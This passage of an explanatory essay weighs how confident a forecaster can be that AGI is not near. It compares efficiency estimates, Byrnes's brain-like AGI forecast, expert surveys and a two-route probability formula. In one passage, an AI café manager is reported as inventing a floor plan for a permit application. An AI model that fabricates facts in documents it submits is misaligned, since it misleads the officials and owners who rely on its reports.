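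| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1 times |
| Amodei | better training methods, broadly defined | about 4 times |
| Byrnes | the core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer itself | about 1.3 times |
| MIRI | catching up with an earlier model | 16 to 60 times |

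Byrnes checks his low figure against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, but they illustrate how cost can fall this far without a new paradigm.

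A design whose advantage appears only in large runs may look ordinary in a university laboratory, and a company may see no reason to test it further. Forethought points out that large clusters also make such a design easier to notice, because an advantage that grows with scale eventually becomes too big to miss. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026 training runs.

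### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden new paradigm

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need neither large computing clusters nor a long period of development. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. His evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, and much the same design lets people learn language, run companies and invent physics. Researchers have failed for decades to work out how the cortex does this, but he thinks someone eventually will.

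He makes several unusually specific predictions about the resulting "brain-like AGI":

- It will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.
- Training it from scratch to a human level will take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides.
- Getting from the first version with clear relevance to AGI to superintelligence, which far exceeds people at almost everything, will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.
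- That step will last between zero and two years.

The last two predictions depend on a contrast with LLMs. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates human text, and its developers then struggle to get beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. It would look useless for a long time, and any obstacle that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would probably have stopped it from becoming useful too. By the time it could do important work that LLMs could not, most of the research would be done. If Byrnes is right, we can infer little about the next two years from the absence of an impressive rival to LLMs.

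Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the change would be so abrupt. He expects researchers to find an inefficient version first. A company could run that version on a huge cluster and automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with an LLM or train it on human text to make it useful sooner. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took many years of work. He estimates that even in Go, a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

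Byrnes replied that imitation might hinder a brain-like system. When a person hears something she does not understand, she asks what it means, while an LLM in training learns to repeat it. Greenblatt answered that people also learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data.

The history of LLMs partly supports Byrnes. If his low estimate of progress since 2018 is right, researchers found most of the available efficiency soon after they had the right basic design, and a successor might mature just as quickly. But the transformer's advantage grew with computation, which is a reason to doubt that its successor will need only a gaming card. Byrnes considers the analogy between LLMs and a successor weak evidence either way. He also concedes that inventions with huge profit potential rarely appear suddenly, many years after they became possible.

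### Could AI systems find the new design?

LLMs could shorten the search for their own replacement even if they never reach AGI. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming ten times as fast, a year's work would take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years. Research would go 1.8 times as fast, and the median wait for a transformer-sized advance would fall from nine years to five. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, research would only go twice as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before.

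Scale dependence could make this bottleneck worse. If the advantages of good designs appear only in large runs, a million automated researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips. Forethought notes that scale dependence could also have the opposite effect, because each increase in computing power may make a new set of designs worth exploring. If AI takes over research after one more large expansion in computing power, progress with a fixed number of chips could be faster than the past suggests.

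Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search for a new design only as search engines and programming libraries do. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this view, since they suggest that LLM-based systems can find ideas their developers did not have. But Lean can check a proof within hours, while a new architecture may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works. Designs for lasting learning would also need weeks or months of testing.

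## How confident should a forecaster be that general intelligence is not near?

In one well-known survey, most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. In other surveys, the typical researcher expected AGI in the 2040s or later. The first result is about method rather than dates, though people often quote it together with the others.

### What the AAAI survey asked

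The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, published a survey of researchers in March 2025. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body (AAAI, 2025).

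The sample was also mostly academic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of participants worked at universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. A survey of company staff might therefore have found less doubt about scaling, though those staff also have a financial interest in the answer.

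"Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and "scaling up" covers only part of what companies do. Someone who expects an LLM with a better memory to reach AGI could therefore have answered "unlikely". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that, on another question, most respondents said neural networks would not reach human-level intelligence without a large amount of symbolic AI. That is closer to Marcus's view than to LeCun's. Francesca Rossi, a past president of AAAI, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that some models could solve Olympiad problems but still failed at simple arithmetic. She cited this as a reason to doubt that scale is enough, and gave no date for AGI.

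The AAAI question didn't specify a date either. A respondent who expects researchers to find the missing method in 2028 and one who expects it in 2090 could both answer "very unlikely". The result is evidence that experts doubt scaling, but it can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive.

A smaller survey did ask about both. In October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample before rounding. Yet 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18%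 must have given both answers. Unless they contradicted themselves, these researchers expect the breakthrough within five years. The percentages are rough because there were only 103 respondents, but some experts clearly think that current methods are inadequate and that AGI is near.

### What the surveys with dates asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

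When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Such a large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and neither date is precise. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

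A forecast with a distant median can also include a substantial chance of early arrival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, provided that science continued without disruption. The 2047 median was therefore not proof that AGI was at least four years away.

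The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

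Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that possibility gives a 20% chance by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050, and 50% only around 2057. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians of many people's answers as one person's forecast.

The question also asks when panelists will agree, which could be years after the system appears, and forecasting other people's opinions is different from forecasting AI. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected its report of an earlier question that asked panelists to predict the panel's view.

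In late July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The median for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. That version replaces the model car with easier requirements, such as a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. A system could pass either set of tests and still be unable to learn a new job.

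The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Its model forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), the project wrote that its timelines had become slightly shorter. An Automated Coder might speed up research a great deal, but it need not be able to do other jobs, so the forecast date for it isn't a forecast date for AGI.

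| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
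| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes four demanding tests | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system passes four easier tests | August 2028 |
| Cybernews survey, October 2026 | a system does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | three to five years away |

Part of the spread reflects different definitions, so a forecaster has to choose one before giving a probability.

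### Combining the two routes

AGI could arrive through LLMs or through a new design. A forecaster can combine the two routes like this:

P(AGI by T) = P(LLMs suffice) × P(they get there by T) + P(they do not) × P(a sufficient new design is invented and scaled by T)

LLMs "suffice" if systems of that kind can ever reach AGI. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so every input below is illustrative.

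Suppose a forecaster is certain that LLMs cannot suffice, and T is five years away. The first product is then zero. She allows three years to scale up a new design, so someone has to invent it within two. Lindy's law gives an 18% chance of another advance as big as the transformer in that time. She thinks such an advance would have a 40% chance of being enough for AGI:

0.18 × 0.40 ≈ 0.07

She should therefore be about 93% confident that AGI is more than five years away. Over a ten-year horizon, researchers have seven years to invent the design, so the chance of a new paradigm rises to 44% and the chance of AGI to about 18%. That is almost as high as the 20% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply for 2039, even though she has ruled out LLMs completely.

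A second forecaster gives LLMs a 30% chance of sufficing, and a 50% chance of arriving within five years if they do. He agrees with her about new designs:

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.07 ≈ 0.20

He is about 80% confident that AGI is more than five years away. The formula leaves out the possibility that LLMs could eventually reach AGI but another design gets there first. With these inputs, including it would add about one percentage point.

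If someone agrees with the AAAI majority and takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% chance that LLMs suffice, the formula gives a five-year total of about 16%, with the other inputs unchanged. This reading is generous to the survey, because "current approaches" covers more than LLMs and a share of respondents is not a probability.

### What Hassabis's 50% implies

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas needed for AGI are still missing. Even so, he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have.

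If a missing idea means that LLMs don't suffice, each route has a weight of 0.5 in the formula. For both of his estimates to hold, the total must be 50%, so two chances must add up to 100%: the chance that LLMs get there in time if they suffice, and the chance that a new design does if they don't. These could be 70% and 30%, for example. A 30% chance for a new design is about four times what the two forecasters above allow.

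Hassabis runs a laboratory that is looking for such ideas, so he may know of promising ones, and he also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Or he may expect the missing ideas to be additions to an LLM, which a company could scale much faster than a new kind of network. In that case his 50% is not an estimate of whether LLMs suffice, and the formula needs a different input.

### Which input matters most

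The next table starts from the second forecaster's total of 20% and changes one illustrative input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Five-year total | High value | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that LLMs suffice | 10% | 12% | 60% | 33% |
| Chance that they arrive within five years if they do | 20% | 11% | 80% | 29% |
| Chance that a new paradigm is enough for AGI | 20% | 18% | 80% | 25% |
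| Time needed to scale a new design | 4 years | 18% | 1 year | 24% |

Over these ranges, the total depends most on the chance that LLMs suffice. Each extra 10 percentage points in that chance adds about 4 points to the total, because LLMs already exist and a new design still has to be invented. The in-principle claim therefore matters a great deal to a five-year forecast, though it can't settle one. How soon LLMs would reach general intelligence matters almost as much, and the in-principle debate does little to help estimate that.

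If a forecaster is certain that LLMs cannot reach general intelligence, her probability of AGI within five years depends on what she expects of the next paradigm. If she allows four years for scaling it and gives it a 20% chance of being enough, that probability is 2%. If she allows one year and gives it an 80% chance, the probability is 25%. Two people who agree about LLMs could therefore differ by a factor of twelve on how likely AGI is within five years.

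### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in its 2022 tournament of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

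One surprise is weak evidence, because some unlikely outcomes are expected in a tournament of 172 questions. The forecasts on four questions about AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, are stronger evidence. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened in the past, which works badly when progress speeds up.

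The institute's newer panel has had similar surprises. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Experts disagreed widely. One quarter gave about 81% and another only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI announced its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years would be 4% a year. If the proof holds, the event came far earlier than the median expert had reason to expect, although it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

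In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that the best model completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours. METR had therefore recorded most of the growth that experts expected by the end of the year within three weeks of the survey opening.

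These surprises are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. Several probably happened because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers worked better than expected.

Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, by contrast, have usually been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Taylor graded also overestimated AI.

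Opinion can also reverse within months. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded an explanation of why experts' timelines had become longer. Wiblin (2026) admits in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that views had already begun to change, because Claude Opus 4.5 had convinced many programmers that AI agents worked. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. He had changed his mind about programming agents, which isn't the same as expecting AGI soon. But when informed people can change their views this quickly, a five-year forecast shouldn't rely heavily on what they think in any one month.

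### Why benchmark surprises carry over only partly

An AI can pass a benchmark with only a few of the abilities that stricter definitions of AGI require. Suppose AGI requires all ten of a set of abilities, and in 2026 a forecaster expects AI to acquire eight by 2034 and the other two by 2045. If AI acquires the eight in half the time she expected, by 2030, her date for AGI should still be 2045, unless the faster progress is evidence about when the other two will arrive.

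The missing abilities may also be harder to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt quickly. The head of a company gets slow, ambiguous feedback on a decision, and may never find out whether another choice would have been better. Wiblin calls tasks like this "messy" and compares results on them with results on tasks that can be scored quickly.

Progress has been very fast on well-specified tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of such tasks, drawn from office work in 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The graders in the later test were AI systems, and human graders might have favored the model less.

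Results on messy work are much weaker. The company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food, bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them, and invented a floor plan for a permit application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a San Francisco shop under another AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. On AA-Briefcase, a test built around a month of work in fields such as product management, Fable completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

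New cafés often lose money under human managers too, and two businesses are a tiny sample. Wiblin also thinks AI has improved at messy work, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". Nobody has a common scale for comparing that improvement with progress on clean tasks, so we don't know whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is growing or shrinking.

A forecaster can still allow for some of the lesson from benchmarks to carry over to AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, about 13 years after the survey, if it arrives this century. If every advance takes half as long as experts expect, that date moves to about the end of 2032. If the lesson from benchmarks applies only weakly and AGI takes three-quarters as long, the date moves to 2036. The past record supports an earlier date than the experts gave, but a forecaster can't determine from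 it which correction to use.

### The case for high confidence

A sceptic could give LLMs a 10% chance of being enough for AGI, and AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years if they are. The sceptic could also give the next paradigm a 20% chance of being enough. With the same time for scaling, the chance of AGI within five years is about 6%, so the sceptic would be about 94% confident that it is further away.

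He can defend each input. If training on mathematics and code improves messy work only slightly, LLMs might become superhuman programmers but remain poor managers, and they would still not retain what they learn. Even if LLMs could overcome both problems, they might not do so in time. METR's rule of thumb is that when a model succeeds at half of tasks of a given length, it always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group, so a company could not yet dismiss the people who do the work. Wiblin adds that by 2030 the AI industry may be using so much of the world's new chip supply that it can no longer expand its training runs as quickly. Dozens of new designs proposed as replacements for attention have failed to displace it.

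Much higher confidence is difficult to justify. Suppose someone gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance within seven years and is certain that LLMs cannot reach it. If scaling up a new paradigm takes three years, four years remain to invent one, and Lindy's law gives a 31% chance of that happening. To keep the overall chance below 0.1%, the forecaster would need to give the new paradigm less than about a 0.3% chance of being enough for AGI. In 2018 the first GPT model was a research project that few people outside the field had heard of, and seven years later its successors were winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. These successors are not AGI by most definitions, but most experts in 2018 would have considered their abilities very unlikely.

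The sceptic should become less confident if an AI manager ran several ordinary businesses for a year and earned about as much as human managers in similar ones. He should then think it more likely that LLMs suffice and expect that they could reach general intelligence sooner. A training experiment could have a similar effect if a model trained further only on problems with automatic checkers also became much better at long, open-ended projects. That would mean companies could train models for messy work with methods they already have. A new design whose advantage over transformers grew with size would raise his estimate that general intelligence could come from something other than LLMs.

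### The case for low confidence

A forecaster who takes near-term AGI more seriously might give LLMs a 50% chance of being able to reach it. She might put the chance of AGI within five years at 60% if they can, and at 15% if it requires a new design. Her overall chance of AGI within five years is then about 38%, so she is only 62% confident that it is more than five years away.

She can point out that useful agents arrived without the advances that sceptics had called necessary. In late 2025, Patel's guests were arguing that AI needed far greater reliability, continual learning or a new architecture before it could do significant jobs. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or world models before agents became useful, and he attributes the change to more scaling and reinforcement learning. The sceptics may still be right, since agents don't yet do whole jobs well, but their list of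 obstacles was a poor guide to what would improve next.

The usual signs that AGI is far off have also become weaker. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He meant that no strong measurement now rules out an early date. That is a good reason not to be highly confident that AGI is not near, but it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive in four years.

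AI could also speed up the search for better methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether, in the next few years, AI might progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month. Progress that fast would bring both routes forward.

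The main reason to doubt that automating AI research would greatly speed up progress is the shortage of chips for experiments. Wiblin suggests that Anthropic might replace all its staff with AI and find that progress only doubles. He mentions a researcher who said that a year's work from his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Such productivity gains have only kept AI progress roughly steady, because the remaining problems have become harder.

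The forecaster should become more confident that AGI is not near if models kept improving on benchmarks while AI-run businesses kept losing money for the same reasons. She should also become more confident if a much larger training run brought no jump in ability, since Wiblin attributes the sudden improvement in Claude Mythos mainly to its size, or if an Automated Coder arrived on schedule but did not noticeably speed up AI research. Suppose that after two years of such results she cut the chance that LLMs suffice to 35%, and the chance that they reach AGI within the next five years, if they do suffice, to 30%. If she kept her estimate for new designs the same, her total chance of AGI within five years would fall from 38% to about 20%.
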